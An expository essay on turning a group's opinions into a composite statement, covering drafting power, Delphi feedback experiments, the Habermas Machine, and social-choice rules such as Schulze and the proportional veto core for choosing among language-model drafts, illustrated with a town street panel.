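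Merging also allows members to disagree about the arrows, but most work on it, including Chen and Endriss's theorems, assumes that they all consider the same arguments. Some methods first expand each member's graph to include arguments she hadn't thought of. Bodanza and colleagues also report a risk that members who know different arguments can influence the result by choosing which ones to reveal. Member 5 might keep quiet about the council's finances if he wanted the street closed.

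The graph may also be worth drawing even if nobody uses it to calculate a verdict. *A qualitative decision-making approach overlapping argumentation and social choice* starts from the hypothesis that people are more likely to accept a decision if they understand the arguments behind each other's preferences. A graph also lets members see and correct the clerk's interpretation. Before relying on it, the clerk could remove each arrow in turn and see whether closure still stands. If removing an arrow changes the result, the clerk should ask the person who wrote the sentence it came from what she meant.

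## The intermediary who writes the composite

After a clerk collects the street panel's reasons and checks them with the members, the town still has no text to publish. The clerk could write either of these composites from the panel's original votes.

> Two thirds of the panel expect much cleaner air if the high street closes to cars, and two thirds expect the shops to survive. Members disagree on whether the town would get both.

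> Two thirds of the panel want the high street to stay open to cars. Some fear that closing it to cars would ruin the shops, and others doubt that it would make the air much cleaner.

Both drafts are accurate, but someone who read only the first would probably guess that the panel favours closure, which six of its nine members oppose.

### What a drafter decides

The first draft leaves out the verdict, and the second leaves out that most members expect cleaner air. Neither mentions the school crossing that Member 4 wrote three sentences about. Any short text must omit most of what nine people wrote, and a reader who hasn't seen the original answers can't tell what is missing.

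Order matters too. "The air would be cleaner, although some shops might close" and "Some shops might close, although the air would be cleaner" make the same two claims but give different impressions of which one matters more.

The drafter also decides how strong each reason sounds. Three of the nine members think the shops would fail, and the clerk could call them "some members", "a third of the panel" or "a substantial minority". If one of them wrote that the butcher "might struggle" and another that the chemist "will be gone by Christmas", the clerk has to choose one verb for both, such as "fear", which sounds like a feeling, or "expect", which sounds like a forecast.

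The intermediary also has to choose whose language to use. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, notes that institutions often don't take ideas seriously unless people express them in the proper terms. Language models could help by turning personal stories into the structured arguments that officials expect, or by putting official documents into plain words. But rewording can change a claim. Sharoff gives an example from iDem, a European project that builds tools for simplifying text. The original sentence said that life expectancy at birth in Scotland in 2018–20 was 76.8 years for males and 81.0 for females. The simplified version said that babies born in those years "were expected to live" 77 years if they were boys and 81 if they were girls. Official life expectancy normally describes how long people would live if death rates never changed. It isn't a forecast for those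 babies, who will live longer on average if death rates fall. The simplified version is much easier to read, but few readers would notice that its claim is different.

The drafter also decides when to stop revising. Each round of comments moves the text towards the people who are still commenting, so a drafter who stops after one round may publish a different composite from one who continues until the last objector gives up.

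### Accepting or amending a draft

Members can usually vote on a draft, but this gives them less control than it seems to. In 1978 the American social scientists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed the power of someone whose proposal others can only accept or reject. Suppose the street panel is deciding how many days a week to close the street, and its members' favourite numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Each member prefers whichever option is nearer to their favourite, and if the draft fails, the street stays open all week.

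The chair wants the street closed every day. A draft for seven days would fail by 5 votes to 4. A draft for six days might also fail, because the two members who want three days dislike six days as much as no closure. A draft for five days would pass by 6 votes to 3. If members could amend that draft to three days, the amendment would pass by 5 votes to 3, with one member indifferent. The chair therefore gains two days by controlling the draft, and could gain more if members disliked the fallback of no closure more strongly.

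Allowing amendments solves this problem when the group is only choosing a number. It works less well for a text, because an omission can survive a vote as easily as an inclusion can. Suppose three members want the composite to mention noise in the evenings, two think this would be a distraction, and four don't mind and vote to leave the draft as it is. Of the nine votes, a motion to add the noise would get three and a motion to remove it would get two, so the clerk's choice stands whether or not the draft mentions it.

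A town can reduce the clerk's power by publishing the original answers next to the draft, so that members can see what the clerk left out. It can also require a vote on any reason that, say, three members want to include, with no presumption in favour of the draft.

### One text at Camp David

Drafting power can also help people who would never agree on a text by themselves. In September 1978, US President Jimmy Carter hosted the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, at Camp David. The two leaders got on badly, so the Americans wrote a draft, took it to each side separately, asked for objections and revised it. They went through about 23 drafts in 13 days. Roger Fisher and William Ury later popularized this method, called the single negotiating text, in their book *Getting to Yes*.

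With this method, neither side has to accept the other's proposal. The drafter asks each side for criticism, which people can give without conceding anything, and learns from it what each side cares about. At the end, each leader had to choose between one finished text and no agreement.

The drafters could not settle every disagreement with better wording. They left Jerusalem out of the main text, and each government set out its position in a separate letter. Carter also wrote to Begin acknowledging that Begin would read "Palestinians" as "Palestinian Arabs" and "West Bank" as "Judea and Samaria". Afterwards the two men disagreed about a promise to stop building settlements. Carter understood it to cover the whole of the coming talks on Palestinian self-government, while Begin said he had agreed to three months.

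At Camp David, Egypt and Israel could each refuse to sign, so the Americans had to find a text that both preferred to no agreement. A panel that decides by majority gives its members less protection, because the clerk can ignore three of the nine and still get a majority. Even a veto doesn't protect people who are left out of the talks. The Palestinians, whose future took up much of the text, had no delegation there to object to the drafts. Shopkeepers who aren't on a town's panel likewise can't object if the town asks only panel members to comment on the composite.

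### Summaries between anonymous rounds

In the Delphi procedure, a moderator writes the summaries that panel members see between rounds. Experiments with the procedure offer some evidence of how an intermediary's text affects a group. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) lists moderation style and the kind of feedback among the features that may affect whether people change their minds.

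Sackman, who in 1974 had advised against using conventional Delphi, charged that its consensus came from manipulated suggestion. If a moderator keeps showing people where the middle of the group is, they may move towards it without learning anything. Defenders such as Peter Goldschmidt replied that Sackman had mistaken the failings of badly run studies for failings of the method. That reply doesn't fully answer the charge, because a summary could have this effect even in a well-run study. One way to test for it is to change the summary and see whether people's answers shift with it.

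Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications*, had 21 participants set goals for an imaginary transport project. The participants submitted 77 objectives, which the organisers grouped into nine goals. The participants then rated each goal's importance on a nine-point scale over four rounds. After the first round, the organisers gave them false ratings for the goal of keeping building and operating costs down. They chose this goal because the group had largely agreed about it, and they made its average rating look much lower than it was.

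In the second round, several people lowered their ratings. Scheibe and colleagues then showed participants the true second-round results, and most of the shift disappeared. The researchers suggest that people had compromised between their own opinion and what they thought the group believed, then returned to their own opinion when the group seemed closer to it than they had feared.

They also report a small lasting effect. The goal's average fell from 6.14 in the first round to 5.86 in the fourth, and it was the only one of the nine averages to fall. But this is weak evidence of lasting influence, because the experiment had no comparison group and the averages for other goals rose by up to 0.9 without any deception. The second-round shift is more convincing, and it suggests that one misleading summary does limited harm if an honest one follows. A moderator who slants every summary the same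 way would give the group no chance to recover. Later in the 1970s, organisers gave panels of US Air Force officers false statistics and largely succeeded in moving the answers where they wanted, and extra rounds strengthened the effect.

Scheibe and colleagues also found that the people who conformed most to the majority were the least happy with the process. They could not tell which caused the other, but they worried that anonymity might let people agree on paper while keeping their original opinions. If so, a town could publish a composite that most members had accepted but few would defend.

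Honest feedback influences people too. *Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) analysed five Delphi studies in which 628 mental health professionals judged which aspects of a patient's life were relevant to assessing or treating schizophrenia. Before answering a second time, they saw what percentage of the panel had called each item relevant. They changed only 11 per cent of about 108,000 answers. Support tended to rise for items that at least 75 per cent had called relevant and to fall for items below that level, even those a majority had supported.

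When support was at least 75 per cent, people who had called an item irrelevant changed their answer about 46 per cent of the time. Below that level, people who had called an item relevant changed about 26 per cent of the time, and those who had called it irrelevant about 13 per cent. (The last two figures assume that Barrios and colleagues count an item with less than 75 per cent support as one the group rejected, the reading that best fits their other results.)

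Barrios and colleagues think people follow a majority only when it looks strong. But their instructions may explain part of the pattern. They asked for as short a list as possible, which gave people a reason to drop items with lukewarm support whatever others thought. They also had no control group that answered twice without feedback. Still, a clerk should be careful with the phrase "most members", because it covers both 60 and 80 per cent, and these results suggest members might react to those two figures in opposite ways.

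### Giving reasons as well as numbers

If people follow the majority because they see only numbers, a moderator could try telling them why others answered as they did. Information can help. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) asked two groups 20 general-knowledge questions. Telling people where their answer stood within the group was no more useful than giving them the median and the middle range. Also giving them a relevant fact led people to change more answers and made the group more accurate.

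A fact about a general-knowledge question is easier to check than a reason for a forecast. In *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) found that people were more likely to change their forecast if they had little confidence in it or were in a minority. Adding written reasons to the numbers pulled people towards the majority whether or not the majority was right. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, see a similar problem with confidence, which may act as a sign of status even when it is a poor guide to expertise.

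One possible explanation is that a set of reasons also shows how many people are on each side. If the clerk passes on every answer from the street panel, members will read six paragraphs against closure and three in favour, and could follow the majority without judging the arguments. The clerk could instead send members the best case for each side, at about the same length, but would then also have the power to decide which case is best. If the summary hides the numbers completely, a member can't tell whether an argument comes from one neighbour or from six.

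Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, compared two groups of experts in a real Delphi study. One group received reasons and summary statistics, and the other received only reasons. The two groups changed their opinions to a similar degree. But in one of the questionnaire's two sections, agreement developed differently between the groups, mainly because it fell among the experts who saw only reasons. More experts dropped out of the group that also received statistics. The experts later said they preferred to receive both, though they tended to find the reasons somewhat more useful.

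When dissenters drop out, a group can appear to agree more than it does. Belton and colleagues cite evidence that people with dissenting views are more likely to leave when many participants drop out. Suppose a panel is split 6 to 3 and two of the three dissenters stop replying. Support for the majority view rises from 67 to 86 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. The clerk should report how many people left and what they last said, and keep their reasons in the material for the composite.

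Giving people fewer reasons to change their minds might be a good thing if the changes they still make are better ones. According to Barrios and colleagues, earlier work found that people change their opinions less after reading arguments than after seeing statistics. Either way, the number of changes is a poor measure of a summary. In a forecasting experiment by Bolger and colleagues, group size affected how likely people were to change their forecasts but not how much the forecasts improved. With a value question, such as how important clean air is, the clerk can't check whether the answers have improved, a problem that Dalkey and Rourke's ratings already had in 1971.

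### Deciding when to stop

Many Delphi studies stop when agreement reaches a certain level. Barrios and colleagues report that studies have accepted anything from 50 to 97 per cent agreement as consensus, with a median of 75, and that many did not set a level in advance. A moderator who sets the level after seeing the answers can call 67 per cent a consensus if they like the result and ask for another round if they don't.

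Scheibe and colleagues proposed stopping when opinions settle, whether or not people agree. To measure this, the moderator counts how many people gave each rating in two successive rounds, adds up the differences and halves the total, because someone who moves from 6 to 7 changes both counts. The moderator then divides the result by the number of participants. For the goal of making the transport project safe, the net change was 6 of 21 people (29 per cent) between the first two rounds, and then 2 of 21 (10 per cent).

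They treated any change under 15 per cent as stable, since about that share of people changed their rating even when it already matched the most common one. By the third round, eight of the nine goals were stable. The exception was making the project look attractive, where the change had grown from 24 to 33 per cent.

This rule lets a group finish with two stable camps, so the moderator doesn't need to wear down the smaller one. Scheibe and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a rule of thumb. It also measures change in the group as a whole, so if one person moved from 3 to 8 and another from 8 to 3, the change would be zero. For written composites, the clerk could instead check whether new comments still raise reasons that the draft omits. Three rounds of comments only about punctuation would be a good sign to stop.

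### The Habermas Machine

In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a study in *Science* of a language-model system that acts as the intermediary. They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who emphasised the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

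1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate statements, meaning possible composites, from these opinions.
3. A second model, called a personalised reward model, takes one member's opinion and predicts how much that member would agree with each candidate. The system turns the predictions into a ranking for each member.
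4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the winner or a few leading candidates go to the group.
5. The members rank the candidates they receive, and the system returns the winning statement.
6. Members write critiques of it. The system uses these and the original opinions to write and select revised candidates, which the members rank in turn.
7. Members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

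The whole process took about 15 minutes for each question. Tessler and colleagues give 32 as an example number of candidate statements, but a designer can choose any number. They trained the reward model on the participants' own rankings and trained the writing model on statements the participants had rated highly.

Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that Kaushal and Singh (2025) compared ways to combine several language models and found that picking the best of several answers beat the best method in which the models deliberated by a factor of six. In both cases, selecting from several drafts seems to have mattered more than elaborate drafting.

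This gives a lot of influence to the model that predicts what members want. Suppose six of the nine street panel members prefer one candidate to another, and the model predicts each member's preference correctly 78 per cent of the time, roughly what Blair and colleagues achieved on real statements after learning from votes on the same topic. If the errors are independent, the simulated election picks the candidate that most members prefer only about 76 per cent of the time. The Habermas Machine's own predictions may be better or worse. In a group of several hundred with the same split, independent errors would almost always cancel out, but errors wouldn't cancel out if the model regularly mispredicted one kind of member, such as people who tell stories instead of giving arguments.

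Letting members rank the leading candidates themselves corrects some of these mistakes. But they can't rank a candidate that the simulated election has already eliminated.

### What the experiments found

Sharoff reports that 5,734 UK residents took part and the questions covered potentially divisive subjects such as immigration and universal childcare. Zaghouani reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Participants also rated the machine's statements higher for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

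A preference of 56 per cent is a modest lead, and many participants liked the human version better. Tessler and colleagues say the main opportunity is to save time and reach more people, rather than to provide possibly "superhuman" mediation. That seems right. A town that already has a good mediator to work with nine residents would gain little from slightly better wording, but it could never hire enough mediators for 9,000.

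Participants approved more strongly of the statements once they had been revised in response to the critiques, even when the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort people had put in. Groups were also less divided on the issues after using the machine, and a further experiment with a demographically representative UK sample found a similar shift on some topics.

Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, so in a group split 6 to 3, the minority would count for about a third. After the critiques, the revised statements tended to give minorities more than their share. A likely reason is that people who disliked the first statement had more to say about it.

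But the participants' own opinions tended to move the other way. According to Sharoff, support generally grew more for majority positions than for minority ones. A composite can therefore give a minority generous space even as the minority shrinks. Minority members may have read a fair account of the other side and found it convincing, or they may have seen a polished text presented as the group's opinion and decided that resistance was pointless. The Delphi experiments suggest that the second possibility is worth testing, which a clerk could do by asking people for their opinions again a month later.

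### Whether agreement is the right target

Most criticism since 2024 concerns what the machine is designed to do more than how well it does it. Zaghouani summarises three papers from 2025. Volpe argues that selecting for consensus may conflict with the kind of deliberation Habermas himself defended. On Volpe's reading, Habermas thinks good discussion requires some consensus beforehand, but doesn't think it should be designed to end in consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, target and voting method already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández object that replacing argument between citizens with a technical product takes the politics out of public decisions.

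The street panel shows how a search for agreement might go wrong. All nine members could endorse "The high street should have clean air and thriving shops". That statement would probably do well in a simulated election against any draft for or against closing the street, but it would give the council no guidance. A more useful composite would state that six members want to keep the street open, three because of the shops and three because of the air, and that each group thinks the other is mistaken. Few members would choose that text as the best expression of their own opinion.

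Participants rated the Habermas Machine's statements as more informative than the human mediators' versions, which is some evidence that it didn't win people over with empty statements. But a participant who hasn't read everyone's opinions can judge only whether a statement includes her own, not whether it smooths over a disagreement between two other people.

Tessler and colleagues accept that a language model's opacity can undermine the legitimacy of its statements. They respond by building fairness into the design. The system combines the predicted rankings by an explicit rule, which a group can see and change, for example to give minorities more influence. A town could inspect such a rule more easily than a human clerk's sense of balance. But the rule only governs the choice between drafts, so it can't restore a reason that the writing model left out of all of them.

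They also relate the machine to a larger problem described by the American political scientist James Fishkin, who has argued that equality, mass participation and serious deliberation conflict with one another. A national vote, for instance, provides the first two but little deliberation. A machine that can process thousands of opinions might ease this conflict, and critics who prefer face-to-face discussion have to explain how everyone else would be heard. Tessler and colleagues do not have the machine collect opinions or manage live discussion, so a town could hold its meetings as usual and use the machine only for drafting.

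However, AI assistance may keep some people away. Sharoff describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI assisted it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They didn't see actual AI statements, which might have changed their minds. But if sceptics don't write in, even a perfect composite will leave out their reasons.

### Finding what a draft omitted

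Zaghouani proposes safeguards for composites written by language models. Every draft would have to represent the main groups of opinion and at least one minority criticism, and include a line listing the group's unresolved conflicts. People would have the final say and could challenge any clause that misrepresented them. Each participant could make three challenges per round, and those from small groups could make up to two more.

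The proposal also includes a score for what a draft leaves out. Participants or organisers mark the most important criticisms and give each one a weight. For each criticism, a program then uses text embeddings to measure its similarity to every clause of the draft and keeps the highest value.

Erasure = the sum, over all marked criticisms, of weight × (1 − highest similarity to any clause)

Suppose the street panel marks two criticisms, each with a weight of 1. One is that the chemist needs a loading bay, and its closest clause has a similarity of 0.9. The other is that delivery vans would block Mill Lane, and its closest clause has a similarity of 0.4. The erasure score is (1 − 0.9) + (1 − 0.4) = 0.7, of which 0.6 comes from the criticism about Mill Lane.

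Such a score could help a clerk find gaps among thousands of answers. But Blair and colleagues found that embeddings can rate two texts as similar even when one contradicts the other, so a low erasure score shows at most that the draft mentions the subject.

Zaghouani suggests finding out whose answers influenced a clause by removing one answer at a time and having the model write the clause again. If the line about the loading bay disappears whenever the clerk removes the chemist's answer, that answer probably caused it. The clerk would need to repeat the test, because a language model can produce different wording from the same answers. If three members all mention the loading bay, removing any one answer may leave the clause intact, and each member will appear to have had no influence. The clerk then has to work out which members gave the same reason and remove their answers together.

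## Choosing among candidate statements

A clerk with nine letters might write two or three drafts, while a language model can write hundreds in an hour. Nobody can list every other text the model could have written. Members can't read hundreds of drafts, so the group needs a rule for choosing one, often based on predictions of what members would prefer.

### A majority rule for drafts

The Habermas Machine uses a voting method devised by Markus Schulze, both in its simulated elections and when members rank the leading drafts. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2024 version held four simulated elections, each among 16 statements, and that members then ranked the four winners.

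The Schulze rule compares drafts in pairs. A draft that beats every other draft wins. If there is a cycle, the rule looks at chains of victories, and a chain is as strong as its narrowest victory. Suppose four members of the street panel rank three drafts P, Q, R, two rank them Q, R, P, and three rank them R, P, Q. Then P beats Q by 7 votes to 2, Q beats R by 6 to 3, and R beats P by 5 to 4. R's victory over P has a strength of 5, but the chain from P through Q to R has a strength of 6, so P ranks above R. P's direct victory over Q has a strength of 7, and the chain from Q through R back to P has a strength of only 5, so P also ranks above Q and wins.

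Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze rule because it is clone-proof, meaning that extra copies of a draft don't change the result. This matters with language models, which often write nearly the same text several times. Suppose six members like a draft about the shops and three like one about the air. If the model produces three versions of the shops draft and everyone votes for one favourite, the versions might get two votes each and lose to the air draft. The Schulze rule avoids this, but Chooi and colleagues note that it protects only drafts that every voter treats as interchangeable. Two versions that differ by one adjective may not be protected if the adjective irritates some voters.

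A more basic objection to the Schulze rule is that it is majoritarian. If five of the nine members like one draft best, it wins even if the other four rank it last. In the 2024 experiments, minority opinions did influence the winning statements on average, but that doesn't guarantee that a particular minority will have any influence in a given case.

### A veto that grows with the group

Chooi and colleagues propose a different standard, the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group of members the power to block some drafts, and larger groups can block more. Take a draft a and a group T among n members. The group can block a if there is a set S of drafts such that everyone in T prefers every draft in S to a, and

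share of all drafts that are in S > 1 − |T|/n.

Here |T| is the number of people in the group. The proportional veto core consists of the drafts that no group can block. The table applies the formula to the nine-member panel and a pool of 100 drafts.

| Size of group | Drafts that all its members must prefer to the one they want to block |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least 89 |
| 3 | At least 67 |
| 6 | At least 34 |
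| 9 | At least 1 |

The standard gives a very different result from the Schulze rule in a case that Chooi and colleagues describe. A language model produces 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority. Voters don't mind which neutral summary they get. If 51 of 100 voters prefer the insulting summary to the neutral ones and the other 49 prefer the reverse, the insulting summary beats each neutral one by 51 votes to 49 and wins under the Schulze rule.

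Under the veto core, a group of voters can block a text if they all prefer a large enough share of the drafts to it. That share must be more than 1 minus the group's fraction of the voters. Any two of the 49 minority voters can block the majority's text, because they both prefer 99 per cent of the drafts to it and need more than 98 per cent (1 − 2/100). One of them alone can't, because a single voter needs more than 99 per cent. The 51 majority voters can't block the neutral texts, because they prefer only 1 per cent of the drafts to them and need more than 49 per cent.

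A majority still has a lot of power under this standard. Suppose each member of the street panel writes one draft, so that three drafts support closure and six support leaving the street open. If the six opponents of closure prefer all six of their drafts to any draft for closure, they can block all three drafts for closure, since 6/9 is more than 3/9. The three supporters of closure can't prevent this. But if they agree on which two drafts for leaving the street open are the worst, they can block those two, because they prefer the other seven of the nine drafts.

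The core can be empty when there are endless possible texts. If every draft could be improved to every member's liking, the whole group could block any draft in favour of a better one. Chooi and colleagues therefore add a small allowance, ε, to the right-hand side of the formula, which makes blocking slightly harder. They measure a draft by its critical ε, the smallest allowance at which no group can block it, which is ideally 0. The insult has a critical ε of 0.48, because the 49 voters who object prefer 99 per cent of the drafts to it, and 0.99 exceeds 0.51 by 0.48.

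### Finding a draft that nobody can block

Checking every group is impractical, since even nine people can form 511 groups. A simple procedure by Moulin, called vote by veto, finds a draft in the core without checking them. Suppose the clerk has ten drafts. Each of the nine members in turn crosses out the remaining draft she likes least, and the last draft left wins.

No group can block the winner. In any group of three members, each crossed out a draft while the winner was still available, so each preferred the winner to the draft she removed. That leaves at most six of the other nine drafts that all three could prefer to the winner. They would need seven to block it, because two thirds of ten is more than six. The same count works for groups of other sizes.

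For a large population, Chooi and colleagues draw a random batch of drafts and repeatedly ask a randomly chosen voter to remove the worst one left. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this finds a draft in the core with allowance ε, using on the order of (1/ε²) log(1/(εδ)) drafts and removals. This number doesn't depend on population size. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² drafts and as many answers from voters. Halving the allowance therefore roughly quadruples the number of drafts and answers needed.

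A batch needs far more drafts for the procedure to pick out a good one than it needs just to contain one. With an allowance of 0.1, a batch of 30 drafts has at least a 95 per cent chance of containing one in the core. For the same allowance and the same chance of picking such a draft, the formula in the proof gives a batch of almost 10,800, and the first voter would have to name the worst of them. Comparing two texts at a time would be easier for voters, but the procedure would need about 58 million comparisons. A town could get that many only from a program that predicts its residents' answers, and some predictions would be wrong.

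Small batches did much better in experiments than the formula suggests. Chooi and colleagues used 100 invented people at a time, with detailed descriptions of their backgrounds and habits. A language model wrote one statement for each person on topics such as abortion, then ranked all 100 statements as each person might. Each voting rule chose one statement from 20 of the 100, based on how 20 of the people ranked those 20. The researchers then calculated the critical ε of that choice for the full 100 people and 100 statements.

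| Rule | Mean critical ε, abortion | Mean critical ε, trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption, a relative of vote by veto | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0033 |
| Instant runoff, which keeps eliminating the option with the fewest first places | 0.0203 | 0.0050 |
| Plurality, which picks the option with the most first places | 0.0865 | 0.0128 |
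| A statement picked at random | 0.0609 | 0.0072 |

The five voting rules ranked in the same order on all six topics. The veto rule's advantage is partly built in, because it alone is designed to choose from the core. Plurality did worse than chance, probably because a text can be the favourite of a few people and hated by many others. The Schulze rule's average on abortion is more than ten times the veto rule's, but still only about one percentage point, so a statement as bad as the insult, at 0.48, could have won in at most about 2 per cent of those trials. The main reason to use the veto core is therefore protection in rare bad cases.

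The model that wrote the statements also simulated all of these preference rankings, so the experiment shows how the rules perform on a model's estimate of public opinion. Chooi and colleagues found the same order among the rules in a library of real preference data, which supports the mathematical result, but people in a divided town might still not accept the chosen text as common ground.

The core can also include empty statements. "The high street should have clean air and thriving shops" would probably be in the core, since no group would rank it near the bottom. Many drafts can have a critical ε of 0, and Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing among them with another rule, such as the Borda count. Before the vote, the town could also discard drafts that give the council no guidance.

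### Who fills the pool

A group's veto depends on the share of drafts it prefers to the one it wants to block, so whoever produces the drafts affects everyone's power. Suppose a language model writes 100 drafts for the street panel, and 70 of them support closure. The three members who favour closure prefer 70 per cent of the pool to any draft for leaving the street open. This is more than the two thirds they need, so they can block every such draft. The six opponents prefer only 30 per cent of the pool to the drafts for closure, which is less than the third they need, so a rule meant to protect minorities would let three members overrule six.

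This can happen without anyone cheating. The model's training data may have included more articles for traffic-free streets than against them, or the clerk may have mentioned air quality first in the instructions. The Schulze rule is less vulnerable because extra copies of the drafts for closure wouldn't help them. That makes clone-proofness more valuable than the insult example suggests.

Chooi and colleagues accept that the source has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a base model, which is a language model not yet trained to behave as an assistant, because such models seem more politically moderate. They also suggest the method from their experiments, which picks a voter at random and has the model write from that person's point of view. If a third of the voters hold a view, then about a third of the drafts express it. The second method seems the better default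 because residents can understand it and check it by counting. It still depends on how well the model imitates people, and two lines from a resident give it little information.

### Several statements instead of one

A group that can't find common ground in one text could publish several. *Generative Social Choice* proposes a slate, a fixed number of statements that together represent the participants in proportion to their numbers. Each statement expresses a whole point of view. With n participants and k statements, a subgroup of n/k people is large enough to deserve one.

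The paper's standard is balanced justified representation. A slate meets it if each participant can be matched to one of its statements, with about n/k people per statement, so that no large group is left out. A group is left out if it has at least n/k members who would all rate the same possible statement at or above a certain level, such as "excellent", but who all rate the statements they were matched to below that level.

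The algorithm in *Generative Social Choice* builds such a slate one statement at a time.

1. Find the statement whose (n/k)-th highest rating among the remaining participants is as high as possible.
2. Add it to the slate.
3. Match it to the n/k remaining participants who rate it highest, and set them aside.
4. Repeat with everyone else until the slate has k statements.

If the street panel is choosing a slate of three statements, the first round looks for one that would get the highest possible ratings from some group of three members. For Members 1 to 3, that might be "Close the street, because the air will improve and the shops will survive". The next two rounds might produce "Leave it open, because the shops would fail" and "Leave it open, because the air would hardly change".

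The algorithm never leaves out a text that three members would all rate "excellent" while all rating their own statements lower. Suppose it did. Just before the algorithm set aside the first of the three, all three were still available, so it could have chosen the missing text and given three people an "excellent". It chose a statement that did at least as well, so everyone it set aside in that round, including the first of the three, rated their statement "excellent" or better. This contradicts the assumption that all three rated their own statements lower.

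The result depends heavily on the number of statements in the slate. If there is only one, the algorithm selects the text whose lowest rating among all nine members is highest, which tends to favour uncontroversial goals such as clean air and thriving shops. A slate of nine gives each member a personal statement, so it doesn't summarise the town's views.

The proof assumes that a language model can predict any participant's rating and find the best possible statement for a group. A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers prove that no process can guarantee representation if the model can write only for groups slightly smaller than n/k. Even if it can handle an eighth of the participants at a time, the number of requests to the model may have to grow exponentially. But these proofs use artificial cases with a huge number of texts that each appeal to one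 odd collection of people. If opinions have a more regular structure, a random sample of participants is enough, and its size doesn't depend on the total number of participants. The sample size grows roughly with the fourth power of k, so doubling the number of statements could require a sample 16 times as large.

### Two trials with real participants

In November 2023 the researchers tried the method on the question of how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. They asked 100 US residents for their opinions in writing and used GPT-4 to produce five statements. A new sample of 100 residents then rated the five, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the total rating. *Generative Social Choice* reports that 75 of the 100 said their statement captured their full opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". Nobody rated another statement higher than the one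 they were matched to.

Four of the five statements stressed privacy and users' control over their data, and the fifth was about truthfulness. This repetition is appropriate under a proportional standard if most people care about the same thing, but it would disappoint a reader who expected five different views. Seven participants felt less well represented. Several of them didn't trust companies to respect privacy choices or keep data safe, and none of the statements focused on that distrust. The guarantee covers only groups of 20 or more, so it doesn't apply to these seven.

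The trial had no competing slate, so it couldn't show whether the algorithm was responsible for the high ratings. A later version of *Generative Social Choice* replaced that trial with one on abortion, a far more divisive subject. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o the same 100 written opinions and simply asked it for five representative statements. Another 100 people rated both slates on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6).

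| | Slate from the algorithm | Slate from a direct request |
|---|---|---|
| Represented "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| Represented "excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Mean rating of own statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

(A shared complaint means that everyone in the group rates the same statement from the other slate at or above some level, and their own statement below it. A group of 20 would violate the guarantee.)

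The algorithm did slightly better on every measure, but most of the benefit came from simply having five statements. Participants' mean rating across all ten statements was only 2.74, below the midpoint, so a typical person didn't much like a typical statement. The researchers also matched people to statements after seeing their ratings. The results therefore show that each slate had something for nearly everyone, but not that people would have accepted the slate as the group's position.

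When two real ratings differed, the language model's predictions put them in the right order about 87 per cent of the time. A 2025 follow-up by Niclas Boehmer, Sara Fish and Ariel Procaccia extends the theory to models that answer such requests only approximately, and to statements of different lengths. For example, a town with room for 300 words could use 200 on a complicated view and 40 on a simple one.

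### Building fairness into the writing

All these rules either choose among finished texts or rely on a model to write the best one on request. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that this lets the model decide which parts of people's opinions to emphasise. They want members' preferences to guide the writing itself.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In this method, one model proposes a few possible next tokens. For each member, a model given her opinion assigns each of those tokens a probability of coming next. A complete text suits a member well if her model gives it a high probability. The possible texts form a tree that branches at every token, and the task is to find a fair path through it.

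One solution is to choose among complete texts by lottery, with the probabilities set to maximise the product of the members' expected scores. Suppose six members value only a draft for leaving the street open, and three value only a draft for closing it. If p is the probability of the first draft, the product is p⁶(1 − p)³, which is largest when p is 2/3, so each draft's probability equals its share of supporters.

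Such a lottery is in the ex-ante core, meaning that no group could use its share of the probability to make some of its members better off without making others in the group worse off. A rule that always chose the draft for leaving the street open would fail this test, because the three supporters of closure have a third of the probability and could get their own draft a third of the time. The lottery is fair before the draw, but the council still receives a single text, and members on the losing side may not be satisfied with having had a chance to win.

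The lottery is also hard to calculate. With two choices for each of 50 tokens, there are already more than a million billion possible texts. Blair and Larson demonstrated the lottery on an artificial tree with only 81 texts. Longer texts would require choosing whole blocks of words at a time. Blair and Larson prove that this can exclude the texts everyone likes most, and that there is no limit on how much worse the result can be. The fairness guarantee then applies only among the remaining texts. The model that proposes the blocks therefore limits which texts can be chosen, just as whoever supplies a pool of drafts does.

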